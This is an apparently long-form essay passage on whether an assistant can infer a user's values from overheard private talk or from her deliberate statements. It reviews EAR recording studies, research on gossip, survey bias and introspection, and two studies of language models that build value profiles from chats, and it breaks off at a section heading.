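A long record might show what someone is like even if single remarks are weak evidence. In *Eavesdropping on Character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015) coded EAR clips from 186 adults for 14 kinds of everyday moral behaviour. Seven were positive, such as apologising and offering help, and seven were negative, such as bragging and blaming.

Two groups wore the recorder on two separate weekends, four weeks apart for 11 people and ten weeks apart for 73. The researchers checked whether the people who did more of something on the first weekend also did more of it on the second. They used a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the 14 behaviours, the correlation averaged 0.47 in the smaller group and 0.52 in the larger one. In the larger group, it was 0.45 for neutral habits of speech,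 such as how often someone uses prepositions.

The average hides large differences between behaviours. In the larger group, the correlation was 0.83 for offering help, 0.78 for complaining and 0.58 for criticising, but close to zero for gratitude and bragging. A weekend of recordings would therefore be a fair guide to how much someone complains and almost no guide to how grateful she is.

People in the study criticised others in 4.6% of their clips on average, but one woman did so in 22.2% and ten people never did. "I can't stand him" is therefore weak evidence if the speaker says such things about everyone, and much stronger if she hardly ever criticises anybody. The assistant with a reminder to send couldn't tell which was true of her if it had heard only Thursday's conversation, and this is the best argument for listening over a long period.

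Bollich and colleagues point out that people may behave consistently because they are repeatedly in the same situations, and that the recordings don't show anyone's motives. A woman who complains every weekend may be prone to complaining, or she may have an unusually difficult family.

The coders also had trouble agreeing on some of what they heard. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.95 for affection, but only 0.39 for sarcasm and 0.10 for pessimism. One of their examples of sarcasm was "You want my lemonade?? Sure! After you drank the whole thing!" If a clip ended after "Sure!", the speaker would sound generous.

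These coders could hear the speakers' voices, whereas Apple's Recap discards signs of tone. Keeping those signs probably wouldn't solve the problem, because tone is hard to classify even from a recording. In *Cross-species conversations*, Jonkoski, Lorig and colleagues (2026) had hoped to code the tone in which EAR wearers spoke to their pets, but specialists advised them that this was notoriously hard to do reliably. The team then tried only to separate positive from negative tone, found that too hard as well, and coded the words instead. A friend would be better than the coders at hearing whether the woman was joking, largely because the friend knows her.

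### Gossip

Researchers define gossip as any talk about someone who isn't there, so Thursday's remark counts. For *Who Gossips and How in Everyday Life?* (2019), Megan Robbins and Alexander Karan studied gossip in EAR recordings of 467 people. They found 4,003 instances (Warren, *UC Riverside study busts myths about gossip*, 2019). Gossip took up about 14% of conversation, or 52 minutes a day. Nearly three quarters of the instances were neutral, 604 were negative and 376 were positive. The neutral kind is mostly family news like the examples in KAXE's *We gossip about 52 minutes a day* (2019), which include a daughter passing her driving test and an uncle's kidney stone.

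Negative gossip therefore makes up only about 2% of conversation. A system built to notice strong feelings would pick out the remark about the brother and pass over the dull ones, yet these may be better evidence. Suppose the woman had also mentioned that he started his new job on Monday and hates the commute. Coders would mark that as neutral, but it suggests that she keeps track of his life, which is hard to square with wanting nothing to do with him. (It isn't conclusive either, since their mother may tell her everything whether she asks or not.)

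Younger people in the study gossiped more negatively than older people, though not more often overall. An assistant that judged users by a raw count of unkind remarks would tend to rate a 20-year-old as less benevolent than her aunt, even if they cared equally about other people.

### The friend as an audience

The woman on Thursday was still talking to someone, even though nobody was questioning her. Eshin Jolly, a psychologist at Dartmouth, describes gossip as a means of social connection in the university's *Psst! Have You Heard That Gossip Isn't All Bad?* (2021). In a 2025 study of 76 couples, Robbins and Chandler Spahr found that partners who gossiped together more were also happier and rated their relationships more highly. Robbins suggests in an interview with Sanford (*Do Tell!*) that gossip may help a couple build trust and a shared understanding of other people. The study shows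 only a correlation, and happy couples may just talk more. But if Robbins is right, gossiping about someone is partly a way of getting on with the listener.

A woman who tells a friend "I can't stand him" about her brother may be venting, and feel warmer towards him once she has said it. Her friend may have just complained about his own brother, and she may be joining in to keep him company. If the friend knows how often she drives two hours to see her brother, the remark may be a joke between them. Or she may be trying out the thought, and decide when she hears it aloud that it is too strong. She is not lying in any of these cases, and her friend would not take the remark as her considered judgment.

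The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the classic account of unguarded talk in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956). He compared social life to the theatre, with a front region where people perform for an audience and a back region where they relax with their own side. Hotel staff who are deferential in the dining room may mock the guests in the kitchen. Goffman observed that this mockery helps keep a team together, and he warned against treating what people say offstage as more real than what they say onstage. A waiter who joins in may mean it, or he may want the cook to like him.

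In a later essay, "Footing" (1979), Goffman pointed out that a speaker's words may express someone else's position. He called the person whose position they express the "principal". If the woman says "he's just sensitive" in her mother's voice, the principal is her mother, and the woman may well believe the opposite. Her friend hears the imitation, but a transcript would record the sentence as hers.

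In *Concealment and Exposure*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (2002) argues that civilised life depends on conventions of reticence, which keep people's unruly inner lives out of a public space that has no room for them. In one of his examples, two writers meet at a party soon after one has published a hostile review of the other's book. They talk about property and travel and choose not to mention the review, so that the quarrel doesn't take over the evening. They aren't deceiving each other, because both know about the review and the convention.

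Suppose the injured writer goes home and calls the reviewer a fraud. Nagel's account suggests that the writer is angry and has also decided what to do about the anger, and that his decision reveals at least as much about his values as the outburst does. An assistant listening to both conversations might instead decide that the second was honest and the first was an act. The woman who complains to her friend about her brother, and then writes to ask about his new job, may be in the same position as the writer.

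Milan Kundera's *The Unbearable Lightness of Being* draws on a real case of such talk reaching the wrong listeners. Jan Procházka was a prominent figure in the Prague Spring, the Czechoslovak reform movement that ended with the Soviet-led invasion of 1968. He liked to drink and talk with a professor, Václav Černý, and the secret police bugged their conversations. In 1970 or 1971, as Kundera recounts in Eurozine's *Kundera in Slovak, almost*, the police broadcast the tapes as a radio serial to discredit Procházka, and nearly succeeded. In private, Kundera explains, a person speaks ill of friends, repeats himself and "makes a companion laugh by shocking him with outrageous talk". Listeners came to feel only gradually that the broadcast itself was the scandal.

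Procházka had said these things, but listeners at first came away with a poor idea of him. The interviewer in DBNL's *Milan Kundera* says the police edited the tapes to slant them, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of making private talk public. But an assistant's summary is also selective, and even one made in good faith could mislead if it kept the memorable lines and dropped the hours of ordinary friendship around them.

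Unguarded talk still has some value as evidence. If the woman says the same thing about her brother to her friend, to a colleague who has never met him and to herself in the car, a wish to please the friend explains less of it. Some talk has hardly any audience. Jonkoski and colleagues studied 240 people whose EAR clips showed a dog or cat nearby, and found that on average they spoke to the animal in 9.2% of the clips in which they spoke at all. They often told it what they were doing or planning to do. A woman who tells her dog that she ought to ring her brother has little reason to worry about the impression she makes, unless somebody else is in the room.

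### Whether people talk differently when a device is listening

The EAR findings are useful only if people talk much as usual while wearing a recorder. *An Empirical Analysis of the Obtrusiveness of and Participants' Compliance* (Mehl and Holleran, 2007) is the standard evidence. It studied 96 people over two days and 11 people over ten or eleven days. After about two hours, the wearers were used to the device and found it fairly unobtrusive.

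Manson and Robbins repeated the test in California, where the law requires everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording. Their students each wore a large badge that read "This conversation may be recorded". Of the 96 who signed up, 72 completed the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the recording device's effect on their behaviour at 1.4 and its effect on how they talked at 1.3. They mentioned the study in only 1.9% of their recorded conversations.

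However, the same students rated their general awareness of the device at 3.0, the middle of the scale. They hadn't forgotten about it, but they believed it made little difference to them. They may have been wrong. The researchers had no unrecorded conversations for comparison, and Robbins acknowledged to Sanford that there is no way to measure what people discuss when they aren't wearing the device. *Pragmatic Neuroethics* cites laboratory experiments in which participants cheated more when they thought nobody could find out, which gives some reason to doubt the students' belief.

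The recordings also miss people who avoid the recorder. The students who volunteered were more conscientious than a comparison group and scored lower on emotionality, a trait that includes anxiety. They weren't wearing the device in about 8% of clips, and may have taken it off for the conversations they most wanted to keep private. Manson and Robbins couldn't question the people the students talked to. Six students reported bad reactions to the badge, such as disapproval from friends or stares from strangers, and other people may have seen it and kept away.

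Even if EAR wearers do talk normally, they have protections that a commercial assistant doesn't promise. They could delete clips before any researcher listened. The California students deleted about 1% on average, although one removed 39 clips. The recording stopped after a few days, and nothing the coders heard changed the wearer's life. If a participant called her brother impossible, a research assistant would code the clip as criticism, but she would still get phone reminders of his birthday.

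An assistant that acts on what it hears gives its user a reason to be careful what she says. If the reminder disappears on Friday, she may work out that Thursday's conversation was the cause. She could then stop complaining about her brother near the watch, or add "but I do love him" for the assistant to hear, much as some people choose what to click in order to steer a recommendation algorithm. She and her friend might also say less. The EAR studies can't show how many people would do this, because their wearers had nothing to gain or lose by what they said. But a user who talks with the assistant in mind is adjusting her words for a listener, as she might when answering a questioner, and overhearing was supposed to prevent that. A company could avoid this by having the assistant use her talk in ways she never notices. She might then keep talking freely, but she couldn't correct the assistant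 when it took a joke seriously.

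## What deliberate statements reveal and what they hide

When the woman asked the assistant on Sunday to help her keep up with her brother, she knew it was listening and roughly what it would do with her words. She could choose wording for a listener that had never met the family, whereas on Thursday she relied on her friend to fill in what "I can't stand him" left out. She could weigh conflicting wants ("he drives me mad, but I don't want to lose touch") and state exceptions, such as no calls in the week their mother visits, which hardly anyone would mention while complaining over coffee.

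A deliberate statement also commits her to something. If she asks for a call every other week and then snaps at the reminder, the assistant can show her the request, and she can stand by it or withdraw it. It would be odd to hold her to "I can't stand him" in the same way, since she was telling her friend how she felt, not promising to do anything.

All this assumes that she knows what she wants and is willing to say it. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly with surveys.

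### Social desirability

To measure how much people distort their answers, researchers need to know what those people would say if nobody could trace the answers to them. Political scientists usually find this out with a list experiment, which Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in 1984. They divide respondents at random into two groups. People in the first group see, say, four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. People in the second group do the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I sold my vote." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% of respondents have sold their votes, although no individual has admitted it. If only 20% say yes when asked directly, the direct question underestimates vote selling by about ten percentage points.

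*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compares the results of 264 of these experiments, from 92 papers, with direct answers to the same questions. All the experiments covered topics where researchers expected people to hide or exaggerate something.

| Topic | What researchers expected people to do | Direct answers minus list estimates | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
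| Selling a vote | Hide it | −8 points | 19 |
| Voting | Exaggerate it | +7 points | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Hide it | +4 points | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Hide it | −1 point | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Hide it | −1 point | 16 |
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Exaggerate it | +14 points | 21 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | Hide it | −8 points | 13 |

Most of the gaps are under ten points, and the ones for voting and for all three kinds of prejudice could easily be zero. The prejudice results surprised Blair and colleagues, who suggest that either people really hold the views they report or the list doesn't make them feel safe enough to admit worse ones.

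List experiments are also about 14 times as noisy as direct questions, so the pooled results can usually rule out an average bias of 10 or 15 points but not one of five. It is much harder to get honest answers about some behaviour. Blair and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 30 to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their drug use. Because a list experiment compares groups, it can't correct any one person's answer, as an assistant with a single user would need to do.

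Blair and colleagues argue that a person shades her answers only when four things are true. She has an audience in mind, thinks this audience could learn or guess her answer, believes it prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer in some way for giving a different one. The audience can be an interviewer, a neighbour or the state. It can also be the person herself, if there is something she would rather not admit.

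### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that each person who hides a view makes it look rarer, which gives the next person more reason to hide it. He uses this to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell in 1989.

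The 14-point figure for authoritarian regimes fits his account, but it measures only the gap between what people say openly and what they say under cover, not the feedback between them. The gap also varies widely. Blair and colleagues estimate that it is between 5 and 24 points in the middle half of cases, and the estimate from one experiment was 43. People in these surveys may fear prison, which is a much stronger reason to lie than embarrassment.

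Families can exert this kind of pressure on a smaller scale. If the woman's mother was standing in the kitchen on Sunday, all four conditions may have held, and the request would then reflect the mother's wishes more than the daughter's. What the daughter says to a trusted friend would be better evidence of what she wants, as long as she believes the conversation is private.

### Giving reasons

People can be sincere and still be wrong about themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When Nisbett and Wilson asked them why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. According to the abstract, which the blog post *The limits of introspection*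 reproduces, people explain their own thinking using theories about what would plausibly cause such a choice, not "on the basis of any true introspection".

Nisbett and Wilson were making a claim about causes. They accepted that people know a lot about their own feelings and plans, so the woman could be right that she wants to stay in touch with her brother but wrong about why.

Later work suggested that looking for reasons can change what people want. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students about strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who didn't. But students needn't share experts' tastes, so the next study used students' own later satisfaction as the standard.

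In that study, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including two of cats with captions. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others, the control group, wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster to take home. In the control group, 20 of 21 (95%) took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons (64%).

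An experimenter telephoned about 25 days later and asked whether each woman had hung her poster and how much she would want for it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied. Wilson and colleagues think this happened because it is hard to say what is good about a Monet and easy to say what is funny about a cat. The women adopted the attitude their reasons implied, and their original taste came back once the reasons had faded. They weren't trying to impress anyone, because they chose their posters alone and knew they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons.

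The study is small, and its data don't fully support its explanation. Only eight women gave reasons and then took a humorous poster, and the experimenter reached six of them. Women who gave reasons but still took a painting were also less satisfied than the controls who took one, which the theory doesn't explain. The effect seemed weaker among women who had taken more art courses, which might mean that people are harder to mislead on subjects they know well. If so, a woman who has known her brother for 30 years may be less easily misled about him than a student is about a poster.

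Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment. The closest study is *Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering* (Giblin, Morewedge and Norton, 2013), in which some students thought carefully about five posters and others let their minds wander until a choice came to them. On a seven-point scale, the two groups liked their posters almost equally (5.69 and 5.67), and much more than students who got one at random (4.01). However, Giblin and colleagues didn't ask anyone for reasons, and they took their measurements in the same session, so they didn't test for regret that sets in weeks later.

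The finding is unconfirmed, but it suggests that an assistant should be careful about asking "why?" A woman who has just said that she wants to stay in touch with her brother may have trouble explaining why, while his faults come to mind at once. Wilson and colleagues point out that attending to a feeling without explaining it doesn't seem to disrupt attitudes the way explaining it does. Asking her how she feels after they talk may therefore be safer than asking her why she wants to stay in touch.

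### What people say they do

People often describe their values by describing their habits, such as always being there for their friends. *This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013) compared such descriptions with EAR recordings. Students rated how much they did 17 everyday things, such as laughing, commuting and watching television, compared with other people, and then wore the recorder for four days. Across the 77 students analysed, the correlation between each student's pattern of ratings and the pattern in their recordings averaged 0.17. Parents, close friends and partners who rated the same students did no better, at 0.18.

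The task was harder than it sounds, because a student had to know how much other people laugh as well as how much she does, and four days may not have been typical of her. Individual scores ran from −0.52 to 0.72, so some students knew their habits well and others had them nearly backwards. This spread matters more than the average, because an assistant could not tell from a sincere statement which kind of person it was dealing with.

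Some of the error lies with whoever interprets the statement. Kaplan, Raison and colleagues (2018), in *Dispositional mindfulness in daily life*, found that most people expect a mindful person to show more gratitude and affection than others and to gossip and complain less. They compared the mindfulness questionnaires of 185 adults with recordings of their weekends. People who scored higher talked more about what they saw, heard and felt, but their scores had no detectable relationship with gratitude, affection, gossip or complaining. The participants had only answered questions about mindfulness, so an assistant that concluded they were kind would have made the same mistake as the public.

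In a student thesis on food choice, Farber (2026) asked 471 people to rank what mattered to them in food and to make 27 choices between pairs of foods that varied in nine ways. People's stated top priority matched the one their choices implied in only 12.9% of cases, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine priorities. Farber takes this as a sign of limited self-awareness, but 27 choices are few for estimating nine priorities, and some of the mismatches probably come from errors in inferring priorities from the choices.

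### Intentions and actions

In 2002, the psychologist Paschal Sheeran reviewed research on how well people's intentions predict their behavior. Across 422 studies, the correlation between the two was 0.53, which is high for psychology. In studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, however, about 47% of the people who intended to act failed to do so, whereas only about 7% of those who didn't intend to act did so anyway. A statement that someone doesn't plan to act therefore predicts her behavior much better than a statement that she does.

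These studies can't show whether the people who failed to act had wanted to. Caplan would take their inaction as better evidence of their preferences, while Alexander would say many of them had a goal but gave in to an urge. A person may also forget, fall ill or find the clinic closed. The same doubt applies to readers who say they want more serious articles than the ones they open.

The gap between intention and action matters if an assistant treats a stated intention as a prediction, for example if it assumes that the woman will call her brother on Friday and keeps her evening free. The gap matters less if the assistant takes her words as a request for help, since people who reliably do what they intend rarely need reminders.

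### Motives in stories and on questionnaires

None of these studies compares what people say deliberately with what they reveal when they aren't describing themselves. The closest long-running test comes from research on motives. In 1989 David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger distinguished implicit motives, which work without a person's awareness, from self-attributed motives, which people report when asked. To measure implicit motives, researchers show people pictures of social situations and have them write a story about each. Coders then count imagery related to achievement (doing something well), affiliation (being close to others) or power (having an effect on others). Researchers measure self-attributed motives with a questionnaire.

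The motives people express in stories barely match the ones they report, which suggests that the two methods measure different things. In *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, Köllner and Schultheiss (2014) combined results from 6,151 people in 56 samples and found an overall correlation of 0.13, even after correcting for measurement error. The two measures therefore share less than 2% of their variation. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power, where the true value could be zero. Older studies found closer agreement than recent ones. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that early researchers hoped to replace the laborious stories with questionnaires and so didn't publish disappointing results, in which case the true overall correlation is lower than 0.13.

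McClelland and his colleagues argued that the two measures predict different kinds of behaviour. In their account, implicit motives predict what people do of their own accord over long periods, because they enjoy it, while self-attributed motives predict choices in particular situations where other people's expectations are clear. Thrash and Elliot (2002) likewise treat both as real motives, since both give energy and direction to behaviour. On this view, a woman who says that family matters a great deal to her, but whose stories are all about winning, will probably accept an invitation to her brother's wedding and may also spend most of the next ten years at the office.

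The stories differ from private speech, so the comparison doesn't show that what people say spontaneously has little to do with what they state. A participant writes her story at a researcher's request, about invented people in a picture, and knows that someone will read it, which is different from complaining to a friend about a real brother. The coding is also specialised. Researchers developed it by arousing a motive experimentally and seeing how people's stories changed, and nobody has done the same for remarks picked up by a watch.

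The low correlation may also be partly due to the form of the two measures. People write the stories about particular scenes, but they usually answer questionnaires about their behaviour in general. Researchers have tried writing questionnaires that match the pictures and the coding more closely, and one team found better agreement, but others haven't been able to reproduce it. The motive research does show that two samples of one person's language can both be labelled "achievement", for example, and be nearly unrelated. An assistant that filled in a value profile partly from questionnaires and partly from talk could be averaging two different things.

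### Which errors matter for an instruction

Most of this evidence concerns answers to researchers. An instruction to an assistant differs in that the speaker has to live with the result. A man who falsely tells a pollster that he gives to charity loses nothing, but if he tells his assistant to give £50 a month, he will be £50 a month poorer. He also has less to gain by looking good to an assistant.

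The four conditions that Blair and colleagues describe often fail when someone is alone with her phone, but they can hold. Her husband may share the account, or she may worry about what the company keeps. She may also be performing for herself. Someone who asks for a 6 a.m. running reminder may mainly enjoy thinking of herself as a runner, and the £50 argument barely applies here, because she loses nothing by ignoring the reminder.

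A user who doesn't understand her own motives can still make a narrow request with little risk of harm. "Remind me on Friday" can be exactly what she wants even if she doesn't know why. The danger is greater when an assistant asks a new user what matters most to her and stores the answer. She may misread the question, give the reasons that are easiest to put into words, or describe the person she would like to be. The assistant would then keep using that answer long after she had forgotten giving it.

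An instruction also can't be false in the way that a survey answer can, because it doesn't report anything. When the woman asks for help keeping up with her brother, she is using her authority over her own calendar, and the assistant can obey without inferring anything about her character. If it goes further and records that she values family, that conclusion is open to every error that survey researchers have found.

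People give instructions before they know what will happen, a weakness that surveys don't measure. On Sunday the woman didn't say how long she wanted the reminders to continue, or what the assistant should do if she and her brother fell out.

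## How a language model turns talk into a value profile

An assistant could fill gaps like these if it knew what the woman cares about more generally, which it might infer from what she says to other people. The most complete attempt so far uses text messages. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a web application that scores a person's exported chats from services such as WhatsApp, Discord and iMessage on Schwartz's ten values. Messages to friends and parents count as unguarded talk, and they are easier to process than speech because they are already written down, with the sender's name attached.

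### From messages to scores

The application first cuts each chat log into conversations, starting a new one whenever two hours pass without a message. In pilot tests, cutoffs shorter than an hour split single discussions, and cutoffs longer than four hours merged unrelated ones. But when the researchers tried other cutoffs on three logs, the profiles hardly changed between one hour and eight.

A language model then reads each conversation, with labels in place of people's names. The researchers used Gemma 3, a fairly small Google model, because they could host it themselves and didn't have to send private messages to a commercial service. For each of the ten values, the model writes a sentence on how the user expresses it and gives a rating from 1 to 5. A 5 means the user strongly demonstrates the value, and a 1 means they reject it or act against it. If the conversation has no evidence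 either way, the model is supposed to enter "no data".

The model also gives two scores out of 100. Confidence measures how much evidence the conversation contains about a particular value, and insightfulness measures how useful the whole conversation is for understanding what the user values. Together they decide how much each rating counts:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insightfulness/100) × confidence/100

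Suppose the woman and her brother exchange long messages on the night he loses his job, and she offers him her spare room. The model rates her 5 for benevolence, with an insightfulness of 90 and a confidence of 80, so the rating gets a weight of 0.92 × 0.8, or about 0.74. On another evening she refuses him a lift in four words. The model rates that 2, with an insightfulness of 10 and a confidence of 30, for a weight of 0.28 × 0.3, or about 0.08. Her weighted average is 4.7, whereas a plain average would be 3.5. The application repeats this for every value and every chat log, which gives the user a separate profile for each relationship.

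The weights keep small talk from dominating the profile, but they also usually favour heart-to-hearts over practical arrangements, because the prompt describes the top of the insightfulness scale as "introspective". If the woman agrees to collect her brother from the station at midnight, her message may carry little weight, even though it commits her to giving up an evening. The same model produces both the weights and the ratings, so a confident misreading counts for more than a hesitant one.

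### What the profiles captured

Koo and colleagues tested the application on 79 chat logs from 18 people, most of them young and all with at least some university education. To check whether the profiles differed between relationships, they built each one from 70% of its conversations, then matched each conversation they had held back to the profile it most resembled. The match was correct 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing.

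The scores therefore contain some information about who the user was talking to, but that information may not be about values. One man scored high on achievement in a Discord group that, he pointed out, existed to finish video games as fast as possible. Another, who uploaded chats from two group projects, scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the one he led, which he attributed to having to direct people. A woman was surprised by her high score for self-direction with her boss, until she reread the messages and noticed how much freedom the boss gave her. Topic and role could be enough to tell these chats apart, regardless of what the three users valued.

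Koo and colleagues say they measure "demonstrated values", the values a person expresses within one relationship, and they treat no relationship's profile as more authentic than another. An assistant that kept a single profile would have to combine these profiles, and the result would depend on whom the user talks to most. If the woman messages her colleagues all day and her brother once a week, a simple average over conversations would mainly describe her at work.

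The researchers also checked the profiles against people's own impressions. Before seeing any results, each participant rated up to ten statements that they showed more of some value towards one person or group than towards another. Excluding neutral answers, participants agreed with the application about the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

However, the application had selected the statements, asking only about the largest of the statistically significant differences. Koo and colleagues argue that people are poor judges of subtle differences in how they come across, so a disagreement about a small difference wouldn't show who was wrong. That is a fair reason, but the selection makes 71.2% agreement closer to a best case than to a typical result. Users still disagreed with the application on more than a quarter of these differences.

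The ratings also fitted Schwartz's circle. Scores for neighbouring values tended to rise together (an average correlation of 0.26), and scores for opposite values tended to move in opposite directions (−0.17). The prompt weakens this evidence because it told the model to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory. A model that learned the theory in training might reproduce the pattern whatever the chats contained.

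Participants also filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, but Koo and colleagues report no numerical comparison between the questionnaire answers and the chat profiles. Some participants compared the two themselves, and one said he cared about achievement far more than his chats suggested.

### A month of chat against a questionnaire

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) did compare a model's scores with a questionnaire, but it used conversations with a chatbot instead of messages to other people. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, an AI companion that the researchers had instructed to talk like a good friend. Day's instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages, on topics from Thai food to burnout. They also completed a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire that covers all 19 values, and a language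 model answered the same items for them, using only the chats.

On the six-point scale, the model matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would match about 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time. The correlation between the model's and the participants' scores for whole values was about 0.58, which the researchers call moderate.

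Some of this agreement may come from knowing what people in general are like. Most people rate benevolence above power, and a model could get that right without reading anyone's chats. The results for single values strengthen this suspicion. On the value of thinking for oneself, the model came within one point 74.6% of the time, but it scored only 0.01 on a statistic that corrects for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Participants probably gave themselves similar, fairly high ratings, so a high guess was usually close even if it didn't distinguish one person from another. Their own answers to the three items on this value were also inconsistent, which made their scores harder to predict. On humility, the model came within a point less often, 58.7% of the time, but its corrected score was 0.48, the highest of the 19 values. The humility result is more useful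 to an assistant because an assistant has to serve one particular user.

The researchers then showed each participant two unlabelled charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the model. Fifteen of the 20 said the questionnaire's chart represented them better. Of the five who preferred the model's, one realised she had misread some of the questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to pick the middle of any scale. The questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard for judging the model.

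In another test, a model answered questions as if it were the participant. Two questions were the same for everyone, and each participant wrote three more, on topics such as what love means to them. For each question, participants read four answers without knowing how the model had produced them, and rated each from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

| What the model worked from | Wealth and its duties | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions |
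|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants rated answers written from their chat history slightly higher than answers written from the questionnaire, which seems to conflict with the choice of charts. But the difference is small for a group of 20, and participants could rate an answer "like me" because it took their position or because it sounded like them. Only the chats showed the model how they write. One woman found an answer personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights. Answers from the questionnaire rated nearly as high, although it gave the model only 19 numbers.

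### How the profiles go wrong

When a model's score differs from a person's own answer, either could be mistaken. But participants in both studies could read the model's reasons, and their reactions suggest some recurring errors.

When people didn't mention a value, models often scored it as unimportant to them. One man in Yun and colleagues' study gave himself 5 out of 6 for wanting his country to be secure and stable. The model gave him 2 because the subject had never come up. Another man gave himself 6 for caring about nature and also got a 2, although he had told Day about his meditation and thought its connection to nature was obvious.

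Koo and colleagues had the same problem while developing their application. In tests on their own chats, 38% of Gemma's ratings were 1s, a score that is supposed to mean the user opposes the value. Only 3.4% of the ratings from GPT-5.2, a larger OpenAI model, were 1s, and it entered "no data" in more than two thirds of the cases that Gemma rated 1. The researchers then told Gemma that an absence of evidence isn't evidence of opposition, and its share of 1s fell to 20%. This error would most affect loyalties so settled that people rarely mention them, like that of the daughter who visits her mother every Sunday and talks only about the traffic.

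A model can sometimes rate a value accurately even when the user hasn't discussed it. A third man in Yun and colleagues' study hadn't discussed national security with Day either, but the model drew on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. It gave him a 5, the same as he had given himself.

Jokes caused a different kind of error. In Koo and colleagues' study, one man's low score for universalism in chats with his mother was based on an exchange that he said was a joke. The threats and religious language in another participant's log all came from silly photographs and a running joke about the film *The Exorcist*. Yun and colleagues describe a man who liked provoking Day to see how it would react. The model rated him 5 out of 6 for wanting power over other people, though he had rated himself 2.

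Larger models should catch more of these jokes than Gemma, as Koo and colleagues expect. They may still miss the one about *The Exorcist*, because understanding it required photographs and shared history that weren't in the log.

The model in Yun and colleagues' study also wrongly scored shyness as concern for one's image. One woman told Day that she lived as if embarrassed to exist, and the model gave her 6 for wanting never to be shamed. She had rated herself 3 and said she didn't really care what other people thought.

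A model can also mistake one part of a person's life for the whole. A woman told Yun and colleagues that if she kept talking about her job, Day would base its impression of her on it. For another participant, the model inferred from a cheap but good kebab at lunch that he didn't care about being wealthy. He had rated himself 5 out of 6 on that item and called the reasoning "super forced". One of Koo and colleagues' participants texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important, so his messages to his father would reveal little about that relationship. A watch would pick up his side of the phone calls but miss the texts.

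Errors are hardest to detect when a fluent explanation persuades the user to accept them. The man who had rated national security 5 read the explanation for the model's rating of 2 and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The explanation's only evidence about him was that he hadn't mentioned the subject, yet it made him doubt his own answer. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

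The same man also gives one of the best arguments for inferring values from talk. He had been telling himself a story about why he chose to do a PhD, and he thought a deeper wish to be rich "kind of leaks through" in his chats. He concluded that the model sometimes captured his real position better than his own answers did. He may be right about the PhD, but he had also accepted an explanation based on nothing, so his agreement is weak evidence that the model was right about him.

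Explanations sometimes helped participants correct mistakes, such as a misread question. One woman rated herself 5 for caring about nature, but the model gave her a 2, and she conceded that she did little to help. The 2 may be fair to her conduct, but she might still care about nature more than it implies. When an assistant asks a user to approve her profile, it can't easily tell whether she recognises herself in it or has been persuaded to accept it. Koo and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting people's own impressions before showing them anything.

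### False alarms

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a watch records 1,000 snippets of talk, and 47 of them reveal something about the wearer's values. This matches the 4.7% of snippets in which Atari and colleagues found moral content. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of those 47 (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of the rest (its specificity). These two rates are invented for illustration.

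- True flags: 47 × 0.90 ≈ 42
- False flags: 953 × 0.05 ≈ 48

More than half of the 90 flagged snippets would therefore be unrelated to her values. Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help, because catching every relevant snippet would add only five true flags. Raising its specificity to 99% would cut false flags from 48 to about 10.

The result depends heavily on what share of talk reveals something about values, and Schwartz's list covers much more than morality. If the share were 20%, the same detector would produce 180 true flags and 40 false ones. Nobody knows the share, and language models disagree about it even when they read the same text. In Koo and colleagues' tests on 245 conversations, Gemma gave a rating 75% of the time and "no data" the rest. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, gave a rating 45% of the time.

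Random errors would partly cancel out over a long record, but errors about one person are unlikely to be random. The detector could misread someone's dry humour in the same way every week. More recording would then shrink the margin of error around the wrong score, making it look better supported.

### Learning the style instead of the value

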